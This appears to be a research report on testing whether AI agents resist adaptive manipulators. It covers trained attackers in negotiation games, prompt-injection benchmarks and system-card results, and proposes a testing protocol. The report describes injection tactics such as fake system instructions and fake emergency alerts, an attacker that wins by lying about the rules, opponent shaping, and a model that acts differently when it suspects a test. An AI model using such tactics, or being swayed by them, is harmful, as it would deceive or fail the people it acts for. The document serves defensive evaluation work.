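Nobody seems to have published a test in which a new persuader trains against a model already hardened against persuasion. The hardened Qwen models were tested against persuaders that had not trained against them, and the trained persuaders were tested on listeners whose resistance came from a prompt or a starting belief. These studies show that training can make a model less susceptible and that persuaders can learn what works, but not whether a hardened model would resist a persuader trained against it.

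The closest result comes from bargaining. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports that a trained requester got only 2.1% of what a trained holder had, but the requester does not appear to have trained against that holder.

The missing experiment could go as follows:

1. Start with three copies of one model. Leave the first untrained, train the second on stored conversations, and train the third against persuaders that learn alongside it. Both kinds of training should include good corrections as well as misleading arguments.
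2. Freeze all three. Train a new persuader against each, from the same starting point and with the same budget.
3. Test each pair on new questions. In half the conversations the persuader argues for a false answer, and in the other half it argues for a true one that the model initially got wrong.
4. Record both kinds of accuracy, the training each persuader needed, and how many of its claims it made up. Have people check a sample of the conversations.

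Wallace and colleagues similarly compared training opponents for prompt injection, but tested the resulting defenders only on stored attacks. Step 1 should use varied persuaders, because Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *IB-RL* that sales agents trained against one frozen partner learned to exploit its quirks. The new persuader may also need to practise on easier models first, as the small attacker trained on OpenAI's models did. Otherwise, its failure could make the defence look better than it is.

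If the new persuader moved the second model about as far as the first, after a similar amount of training, resistance to stored arguments would not have carried over. The results from Go and prompt injection suggest this is fairly likely for a model that has only learned to recognise familiar tactics. A model that checks claims against reliable sources might do better, because a false claim stays false however the persuader presents it. Counting fabricated claims would help to distinguish these two kinds of model. If a persuader could win only by inventing evidence, more practice against flattery and false urgency would help little, and developers would do better to give the model a way to verify claims.

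## Negotiation and markets: agents facing scripted and trained counterparts

Each side in a negotiation ends up with a sum of money or a number of points, so researchers can measure an agent's loss without judging whether it was right to be persuaded. A team in Montreal trained new attackers against frozen language models, and then against agents it had trained to be hard to exploit. This is the closest researchers have come to the experiment that is missing for persuasion. Most other tests of negotiating agents still use scripted counterparts.

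### Businesses with fixed sales tactics

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, in which language models buy for customers and sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want the cheapest plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. The buying agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

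To test manipulation, the researchers put false text into a business's public description. They used five fixed tactics:

- **False authority:** invented awards and certificates, such as a listing in the Michelin guide.
- **Social proof:** made-up reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- **Loss aversion:** warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **Basic prompt injection:** a fake system instruction to always choose this business.
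- **Strong prompt injection:** a fake emergency alert that rivals are closed or under criminal investigation.

They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five tactics almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, typically averaging below one payment, although the strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Under injection, they often sent the manipulator all their payments, and the ordinary sales tactics also worked on them. A third open model, Qwen3-14B, paid manipulators very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

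Another experiment in the same market found a weakness that none of the five tactics targets. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model in the manipulation test, took the first offer every time under some conditions. A business that noticed this could win orders by replying faster, without writing anything deceptive. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a bias would reward speed over price and quality. They also note that their markets were static: neither side learned from earlier trades, so no business in the test could discover the bias and use it.

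### A trained buyer and three difficult sellers

The scripted sellers who beg, insult or refuse to move come from an April 2026 study, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Its buyer is a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which practised on 802 products against a fixed copy of the same model playing the seller. Let B be the buyer's private budget, C the seller's private cost and P the agreed price. The buyer's reward for a deal was

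(B − P) / |B − C|

When a deal was possible, the buyer earned the share of the bargaining range that it kept. It earned 0 if there was no deal and −1 if it offered more than its budget.

After training, the researchers rewrote the seller's instructions to create the three personalities. The table shows average rewards on products held out from training.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
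|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Untrained Qwen | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer did best in every column, even though it had never been trained against these personalities. It also earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 played the seller (0.41 vs. 0.18). Its skill therefore carried over to new opponents, at least ones that had not adapted to it.

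The unyielding seller still reduced its reward by 85%. In one published conversation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product. It opened at $10, moved up to $30 and said it could go no higher. The seller believed this and accepted. A seller who had met the buyer many times might do even better, because it would learn that the buyer's "best offer" can be far below its real limit and would hold out for more.

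Scripted tests can show that an agent is unsafe, as they did for GPT-4o, but they can't show what a seller would gain by learning the agent's habits.

### Games in which both sides can gain

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran the test with the sellers' learning restored. They used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds.

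The *prisoner's dilemma* is the simplest game. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The researchers called the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't rely on descriptions of it in their training data.

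In the second game, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each can see how much both players value every item, but they can't talk.

The third, *Trust-and-Split*, adds conversation and private information. Each player is dealt rock, paper or scissors, and then the two divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither sees the other's hand until the round is over. Each sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

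The two players earn the most together if they tell the truth and give all ten coins to whoever values them more. One player then earns 100 points and the other 0, and because the hands vary from round to round, each averages 50. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Models from several families all became greedy when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against copies of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

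### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

To avoid this, Piche and colleagues adapted *Advantage Alignment*, a training rule that three of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. An action's *advantage* is how much better things turned out after it than they did on average in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Let Aₜ be the agent's own advantage in round t and Oₜ its opponent's. Advantage Alignment replaces Aₜ with

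Aₜ + βγ · Oₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹A₁)

The bracket adds up how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting more because γ is slightly below 1. The coefficient β sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent's advantage was −2 in each of the first two rounds. In round 3, the bracket comes to −3.42. A move that helps the opponent by 1 and leaves the agent no better or worse scores 0.45 × 1 × −3.42, or about −1.5, so training makes it less likely. If the earlier advantages had been +2, the same move would have scored about +1.5. The agent therefore learns to help an opponent when the game has gone well for it and to stop when it has gone badly. The rule needs the opponent's advantages only during training, so in use the agent sees only what any player would.

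The agents trained by self-play with a buffer of past opponents, much like the saved copies in AlphaStar's league. In each game, the opponent was equally likely to be the current agent or an older version of it.

In the game with hats, books and balls, removing only the buffer lowered the score from 111 to 83, about what greedy players earn. With the buffer but without the extra term, players ended up greedy in every run of all three games, so more varied opponents didn't help while the reward still favoured taking everything.

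The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperative agents had trained to maximise both players' combined score.

| First agent | Second agent | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
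| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy opponents and got most of the benefit of cooperating with each other. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, telling an untrained model to repay each move in kind led to similar behaviour, but in the other two games such instructions didn't produce robust cooperation.

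### Training an attacker against a frozen model

The greedy agents in the table had not trained against the agents they met, so Piche and colleagues froze several defenders and trained a new attacker against each in Trust-and-Split. Each attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only to maximise its own score.

The attacker did poorly at first against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, but it began to win after about 50 training steps, and its lead kept growing. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this, and in one such game its reasoning worked through the arithmetic without checking whether the claim was true.

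Another attacker learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in the same way, but only after about 150 steps. The whole attack required about 56 hours on one graphics processor and $300 in OpenAI fees.

The same procedure failed against the Advantage Alignment agents. The attacker couldn't get more than its share and learned to cooperate, because that was the most profitable response to an agent that repays greed with greed. This is one of the few cases in which a language model resisted an attacker trained specifically to beat it. But these agents had trained against opponents that were also learning, so the result doesn't show that practice on a fixed library is enough.

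The defenders were not compared on equal terms. The Advantage Alignment agents had trained on Trust-and-Split, while the two OpenAI models had not. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 and ran at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano was the smallest of its family. A current model at higher reasoning effort might not be fooled by a false rule about scissors. The attacker was also built on the same Qwen model as the Advantage Alignment agents, so a stronger or different attacker might have exploited them.

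The training was unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the method on Olmo, another open model, all three runs failed and the model's replies became malformed. The games are also far simpler than real trade. The vending-machine agent that GPT-Red attacked had to handle prices, orders and other customers, whereas these agents only had to ask for a number of coins.

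### Measuring the defender's loss

In poker, the defender loses whatever a best response wins, but in games where both sides can gain, an attacker may earn more by making the defender better off. For example, the attacker trained against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate with them. Two greedy players average 27.5 points, and an attacker that cooperates instead earns more, so its rising score alone would look like a successful attack.

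The measure should therefore be the defender's loss. Let b(π) be the strategy that earns the attacker the most against defender π, let u(π, b(π)) be what the defender then earns, and let F be what it would earn from a fair outcome. Then

loss(π) = F − u(π, b(π))

The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. If both players cooperate throughout, each earns 30, which can serve as F. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

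| Defender | Attacker's best response | Attacker earns | Defender earns | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always defect | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 27 | 3 |
| Always defects | Always defect | 10 | 10 | 20 |

An attacker who defects early against tit-for-tat earns 5 points that round instead of 3. But tit-for-tat then defects in return, and the attacker must accept a round with 0 points to restore cooperation. Defecting increases the attacker's total score only in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate.

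The defender that always defects is the best one if judged by the attacker's earnings, because it gives away only 10 points. But it also earns only 10 for its owner, whereas tit-for-tat earns 27. It resembles a chair buyer that turns down every offer.

This measure assumes that the attacker wants to profit. An attacker who only wanted to do harm could limit tit-for-tat to 9 points by defecting in every round, slightly less than the 10 that a constant defector always gets. In a zero-sum game, the most profitable attack is also the most harmful, so a single number measures both profit and harm. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee for their agents, noting that one is hard to define when both sides can gain.

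Someone also has to choose F. For the company buying chairs, F could be the £100 fair price, adjusted for extras the company really wants, such as quick delivery.

### Sellers who can start again

Tit-for-tat works only if the defender recognises who it is dealing with. Suppose the ten rounds are separate purchases, and the seller uses a new name for each. Tit-for-tat then has no earlier move to copy, so it cooperates every time. The seller earns 50 and the defender 0, the same result as if the defender had been told always to cooperate. An agent trained to reciprocate may have the same weakness if a seller can return under a new name.

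Markets use ratings partly to solve this problem, but ratings arrive only after someone has been cheated. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which sellers know the true quality of their goods and buyers see only the advertised quality. Language-model sellers misrepresented their goods when ratings were the only restraint. They deceived buyers less when they could attach a *warrant*, a deposit that they lose if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. After a successful challenge, the seller earns the price minus the production cost and the deposit, which can be a net loss. The deposit can therefore deter a seller whose tactics the buyer has never seen, if the buyer can check the goods afterwards. However, the simulation did not include sellers trained to find ways around the rules.

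### Defenders that keep learning

All of these defenders stayed fixed while the attacker learned. Researchers working on Go have proposed updating the defender too, but an attacker can also exploit the way a defender learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one copy of a small Gemma model to steer another. The two copies played several matches in a row, and the defender updated itself after each one to earn more. The attacker updated only after the whole series, so it could learn how its moves changed the defender from match to match.

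When two ordinary learners played the prisoner's dilemma, both learned to defect and earned 1 point per round. An attacker that had learned to steer its opponent earned 3.96 points per round, while the opponent earned 0.10, less than if it had never cooperated. The attacker reduced its cooperation early in training, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly cut most of what remained.

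The same method worked in *matching pennies*, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The attacker won nearly every round against the defender it had trained with, though it would have had no advantage against a player who chose at random.

The defender saw only the previous round, had 2 billion parameters and played by choosing one of two letters, so it was easier to steer than a modern agent. But the attacker didn't need access to the defender's weights or learning rule. If an agent retrains on its own negotiations, every counterpart has some influence over what it learns.

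### Losing the habit of refusing

Training an agent for one side of a negotiation can also make it worse at the other. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, one model asks for money and another, the holder, starts with $100 and is told to keep as much as it can. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant persuades someone, as a company might do to build a fundraising or sales assistant. The conversations contained almost no refusals.

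The model gave away 12% of its money before this training and 84% afterwards. Its average gift in the first reply alone rose from about $5 to $30. None of the requests was harmful or forbidden, so an ordinary safety test for harmful requests would not have caught the problem.

A smaller Qwen model given the opposite training, on replies from two models that almost never gave anything, saw its losses fall from 95% to 1%. Across the 15 models in the main tournament, those that refused the opening request most often tended to lose the least. The researchers suggest using the rate of these refusals as a quick test, since 20 games were enough to rank the models fairly well.

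An adaptive attacker could get around such a test by opening with something the holder has no reason to refuse, such as a question about its plans. The models asking for money in this study had not trained against a particular holder, and their instructions forbade deception. The game also makes refusal look better than it is, because every holder was told to keep the money and could get a perfect score by refusing everything. A purchasing agent sometimes has to pay.

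### A negotiator among rivals

An agent can also fail when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulates a freight market in which nine kinds of software bargain on each side, as shippers with goods to send or as carriers with trucks. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, so an agent could agree on a price and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

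One carrier was a small neural network trained by bargaining with one opponent at a time. In a balanced market, it won a job in 62% of negotiations. When there were fewer shippers than carriers, that rate fell to 16% because the network had not learned to account for rivals undercutting it. Its average earnings per negotiation fell less sharply, from $90 to $41, because the few jobs it won paid well.

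As a carrier, a similar network trained against rivals won a job more than 91% of the time in every market, but earned only $36 when shippers were scarce. As a shipper, it made less profit than all eight alternatives in two of the three markets. The researchers traced this to a flaw in its training. The input describing how its other negotiations were going had always held the same neutral value, so the network never learned to respond to it. In one recorded round, it opened by offering about 94% of the most it could afford.

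All the rivals in this tournament were fixed programs, and none had been tailored to either network. Changing the number of customers was enough to expose the first network's weakness.

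## How to test resistance to an adaptive manipulator

Some AI developers now publish results for both stored attacks and trained attackers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes both in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. Its results for a single model range from almost complete resistance to almost none, depending on the attacker.

### Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

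Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on a benchmark of stored prompt injections. On the same benchmark, the rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute and other partners. They took attacks that people had written for public competitions and kept 1,130 that carried over well from one model to another.

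Nobody had tailored these attacks to Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) explains that models used as targets in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants wrote attacks specifically for them. Anthropic therefore reports scores only for models that were not targets. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but every score then describes a model the attackers had never studied.

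Anthropic warns in both cards that stored attacks "can provide a false sense of security". It also uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

Shade is only partly adaptive, because Gray Swan trains it on those 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against new ones. A real attacker wouldn't know the exact scenarios but could practise on the new model.

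By September, Gray Swan had a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table compares the two versions on the same scenarios, with the models reasoning before they act. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes in the last column are filters that check incoming text for injected instructions.

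| Defender | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 | 34.09%, 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The models' robustness ranking also changed under the stronger attacker. Opus 5 was the easiest of the four to attack, although it had earlier looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1. Probes blocked most attempts against Opus 5, but the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario.

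The table partly measures a fifth model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters send it requests that seem to involve hacking. With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 and 57% of those meant for Opus 5. The July test did not include this fallback, which probably explains why the older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. Sonnet 5 had no fallback in the older attacker's test, so the rise in the success rate against it, from 0.3% to 19.47%, is the clearest evidence that changing the attacker affected the results.

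The results also depend on the kind of task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against it.

The most encouraging result came from a test of web browsing. When Opus 5 ran with its strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded in any of 129 simulated environments. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the result as a possible solution to the problem. Anthropic called this test adaptive in July, but it explains that the attacks in the September version were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. That makes the test closer to a fixed set of attacks, though a demanding one, than to an adaptive manipulator.

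### Two other benchmarks

Jain and colleagues let their attackers adapt to each defender during the test. They ran 945 contests over 21 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each playing both attacker and defender. The attackers' success rates started near zero on the first attempt and were still rising at the fifteenth, when the researchers stopped to save computation.

The overall rates hid large differences between scenarios, and a manipulator who can choose the task will choose one where the defender is weak. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Opus 4.6 revealed a protected password in 38, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. When an attacker forged a change to a reviewer's score for a scientific paper, Gemini accepted it in 47 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none.

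Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence by adding a paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped every forged score, but the password attack succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without it. Reporting only the overall drop would have made a remedy for one kind of manipulation look like a general improvement.

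Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful texts as the best single attacker. This is weaker evidence for using several attackers than it looks, because the three together had three times as many contests as one. They found 25 different texts against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini, which equals the number of contests they won against each model. No successful text was ever repeated, so more contests would have produced more texts whichever attacker ran them. The best attacker alone might have found just as many with the same total number of contests.

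*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (June 2026) compares fixed and adaptive jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive method builds a tree of possible attacks and drops the branches that look unpromising. It succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, while no method exceeded 6.1% against Fable 5. The attacker needed no help from a human expert, and it succeeded within one or two rounds of revision, so a tight limit on attempts would have prevented few of its successes.

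### What 300 failed attacks can prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to manipulate the chair-buying agent and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a manipulator fails in all of 300 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%, because a manipulator with a 1% success rate would fail every time in only about 5% of such tests. For n attempts without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n.

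That limit applies only to further attempts from the same source. If the tester ran each of the ten scripts 30 times, the result says little about an eleventh script. In the extreme case, where a script either always works or never does, the repetitions add nothing and the tester has really made ten observations. The limit on the share of similar scripts that would work is then

1 − 0.05^(1/10)

or about 26%. Even this assumes that the next script comes from the same source as the first ten. A seller who searches for an exception is not drawing from that source, so the calculation sets no limit on her success rate.

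In the test with the stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none led to a successful attack. The formula puts the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.1%. The same caution applies to this limit, because the requests came from only 40 scenarios and Anthropic's filters had already diverted most of the other requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who learned to avoid those filters would get different requests through to Fable 5.1.

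### From one attempt to a hundred

The formula applied earlier to GPT-Red, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for k attempts, assumes that the attempts are independent, which can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%.

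Those scores are out of date, but the same pattern appears in other tests. The table includes figures VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6, another older model.

| Defender and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
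| GPT-5.6 Sol, stored attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, older Shade, July | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios. If attacks on Opus 4.5 never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the other 63%, the average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%. The attacker would have succeeded in 34% of scenarios after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, very close to the reported figures. The average therefore understates the danger in a vulnerable scenario, where each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success. The other 37% of scenarios may not be safe either, since a hundred attempts might easily miss a rare weakness.

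An attacker that learns will succeed more often over repeated attempts than its first-attempt rate predicts, because its later attempts are better. Testers can't measure this effect from first attempts alone, so finding the success rate over a hundred attempts requires making all hundred. Jain and colleagues saw no first-attempt successes in 315 contests against Opus 4.6, which still allows a true rate of up to 0.95%. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 13% of the time, so the 7.9% they observed could have occurred without learning. Their control experiment, in which attackers without a memory never succeeded, is much better evidence of learning.

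### A protocol

For a defender such as the chair-buying agent, a convincing test would have nine steps:

1. Freeze the complete defending system.
2. Train new attackers against it from several starting points.
3. Use attackers that played no part in the defender's training.
4. Let people attack it as well.
5. Plot the success rate against the attack budget.
6. Compare the cost of attacking with the cost of defending.
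7. Run the same attacks on a defender with a known weakness.
8. Measure how well the defender still does its ordinary job.
9. Report the highest success rate as a lower bound.

### Freezing the whole system

The frozen system should include the filters, instructions and settings the agent will use, and any older model that handles some of its requests. In the coding test, a score published for Fable 5.1 mostly measured Opus 4.8. Testers should also report results for the model alone, because an attacker may find a way around the filters.

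Test settings are easy to get wrong. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan mislabelled some runs in earlier system cards as "without thinking" because it had not noticed that a change to the default settings had switched on reasoning in the newest Claude models. Testers should also state what the defender remembers between attempts, since memory made manipulation harder in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

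A harder problem is that the defender may recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit conversations, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. Those audits did not concern prompt injection, but an agent that is more careful when it suspects a test would look more robust than it is. Realistic messages and tasks reduce this risk.

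### Choosing the attackers

The test needs more than one training run because attackers can get stuck, as several of the Go attackers did. The small attacker that beat GPT-5.6 Luna learned nothing until its developers gave it easier targets. At least one attacker should start from scratch, another should start from the best known attack, and a third should practice on weaker defenders first.

Some old attacks are more useful starting points than others. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, those found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Testers should therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against a robust model, if they have any.

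The attackers must also be new to the defender. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train and test GPT-5.6, and an independently trained attacker then did far better than GPT-Red against Luna. Ideally, a separate team would build the attackers, using a different model and a different training method. It should also reserve some scenarios for scoring only. Shade practises on the scenarios used to score it, so its success rate may partly reflect tricks that work only in those scenarios.

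Tests should include human attackers because language models refuse to try some strategies, as Jain and colleagues point out, and because human attackers succeeded in every shared scenario in the retest of twelve defences. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported a live bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it released the model, so the July system card had no results from people who could adapt to the finished system.

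### Plotting the budget and the cost

A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the attacker needed. Testers should report the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with separate curves for human and automated attackers. They should also report the computation and time spent on preparation, because an attacker that trained for a month may need only one attempt. If a curve is still rising at the end of the test, they should say so.

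Let B(π, s) be the smallest budget with which any tested attacker reached success rate s against defender π. The effect of training can then be summarised as

delay factor = B(trained defender, s) / B(untrained defender, s)

Suppose a seller needs 20 conversations to find a trick that works on the untrained chair buyer and 60 to find one that works on the trained buyer. The delay factor is 3. If each conversation costs her 50p, training the buyer raises the cost of finding a trick from £10 to £30. That is too much for a seller who would gain £15 from a single order, but still worthwhile for one who can use the trick on a hundred such orders.

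As the Go results showed, the developers should compare this delay with the additional cost of the defence, not the whole cost of training the agent. In laser tag, the cost of training rose far more than the cost of attacking, and few companies would consider that worthwhile.

### Checking the attack and the agent's usefulness

An attack can fail because the defender is robust or because the attack is poor. In poker, for example, local best response missed most of Slumbot's losses under one choice of settings. Running the same attack on the untrained agent, or on one with a deliberately planted weakness, helps to distinguish a robust defender from a poor attack.

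An attacker can pass this check and still be too weak. The older Shade would have passed, since in July it broke Opus 4.8 in 38 of 40 coding scenarios when that model did not reason first. But it missed most of the weakness that the stronger Shade later found in Sonnet 5. The comparison defenders should therefore include some that are almost as robust as the one being tested.

Usefulness needs a separate test, with the same safeguards switched on. In a competition that accompanied their benchmark, Jain and colleagues had a language model judge the defenders' answers to ordinary requests. The median team's defender gave a useful answer 96.6% of the time on the first attempt. An equivalent test for the chair buyer would offer it fair deals, including some with good reasons for a higher price, and count how many it accepts. A fallback also has a drawback, because the user gets an older model's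 work. Opus 4.8 took over about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs in the benchmark of stored attacks.

### Reporting a lower bound

Apart from sampling error, the best attack found gives a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve with a given budget, because a better attacker might achieve more with the same budget. Testers can therefore report that attackers succeeded in 8% of scenarios within 100 attempts, but they can't conclude that the agent resists 92% of manipulation.

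OpenAI draws a similar distinction for its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Objections to adaptive testing

Real attackers have smaller budgets than the attackers in these tests. Anthropic describes its coding test as highly permissive, since outsiders don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent and repeated attempts may give them away. This is a good reason to read the curve at a realistic budget, but not to stop the test there, because attackers can spread their attempts across many targets. Anthropic notes that the same e-mail can go to a thousand inboxes. If the attack works 0.5% of the time, it will succeed five times on average, even though each recipient sees only one attempt.

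Adaptive tests also cost more than stored ones, and their results are harder to compare. Some attacks are still cheap, such as the one on GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano in the coin-splitting game, which cost about $300 in fees. Developers can use a cheaper, frozen attacker for routine checks after small changes and reserve new attackers for major releases.

Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare, but so are results from stored benchmarks. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic included the fallback. Similar rates can also measure different things. GPT-Red's 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol is close to the 3.1% for a single attempt with Gray Swan's stored attacks, but the attackers and scenarios were different. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's rates are not the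 probability of a breach in real use. The best way to make results comparable is to run each new attacker on older models too, as Anthropic did with the stronger Shade.

The last objection is that a failed attack proves little. How much it proves depends on how likely the attacker was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose the testers think there is a 90% chance that the chair buyer has a serious weakness, and let d be the chance that their attacker would find it. After a failed attack, the probability of a weakness is

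0.9(1 − d) / [0.9(1 − d) + 0.1]

If d is 20%, the probability falls only from 90% to 88%. If d is 95%, it falls to 31%. A strong attacker's failure is therefore substantial evidence of resistance, though not proof. Tests on agents with planted weaknesses give a rough estimate of d, but the estimate will be too high if real weaknesses are harder to find than planted ones.

### What fixed libraries are good for

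Stored attacks are still the easiest way to show that an agent is unsafe. If it fails against a published script, testers don't need to train an attacker. Stored attacks are also a realistic threat, since many people will copy an attack they have read about and never improve it.

Their other main use is to check updates. A new version of the chair buyer might do better overall but fall for a trick that the previous version had learned to resist. Running the same library on both versions will reveal this, and because the texts are identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the agent. Developers can add each successful attack from the adaptive tests to the library, which also makes it better training material.

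A library becomes less useful over time. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. Such a library can still catch old mistakes, but developers can no longer use a perfect score as a reason to skip the adaptive test.
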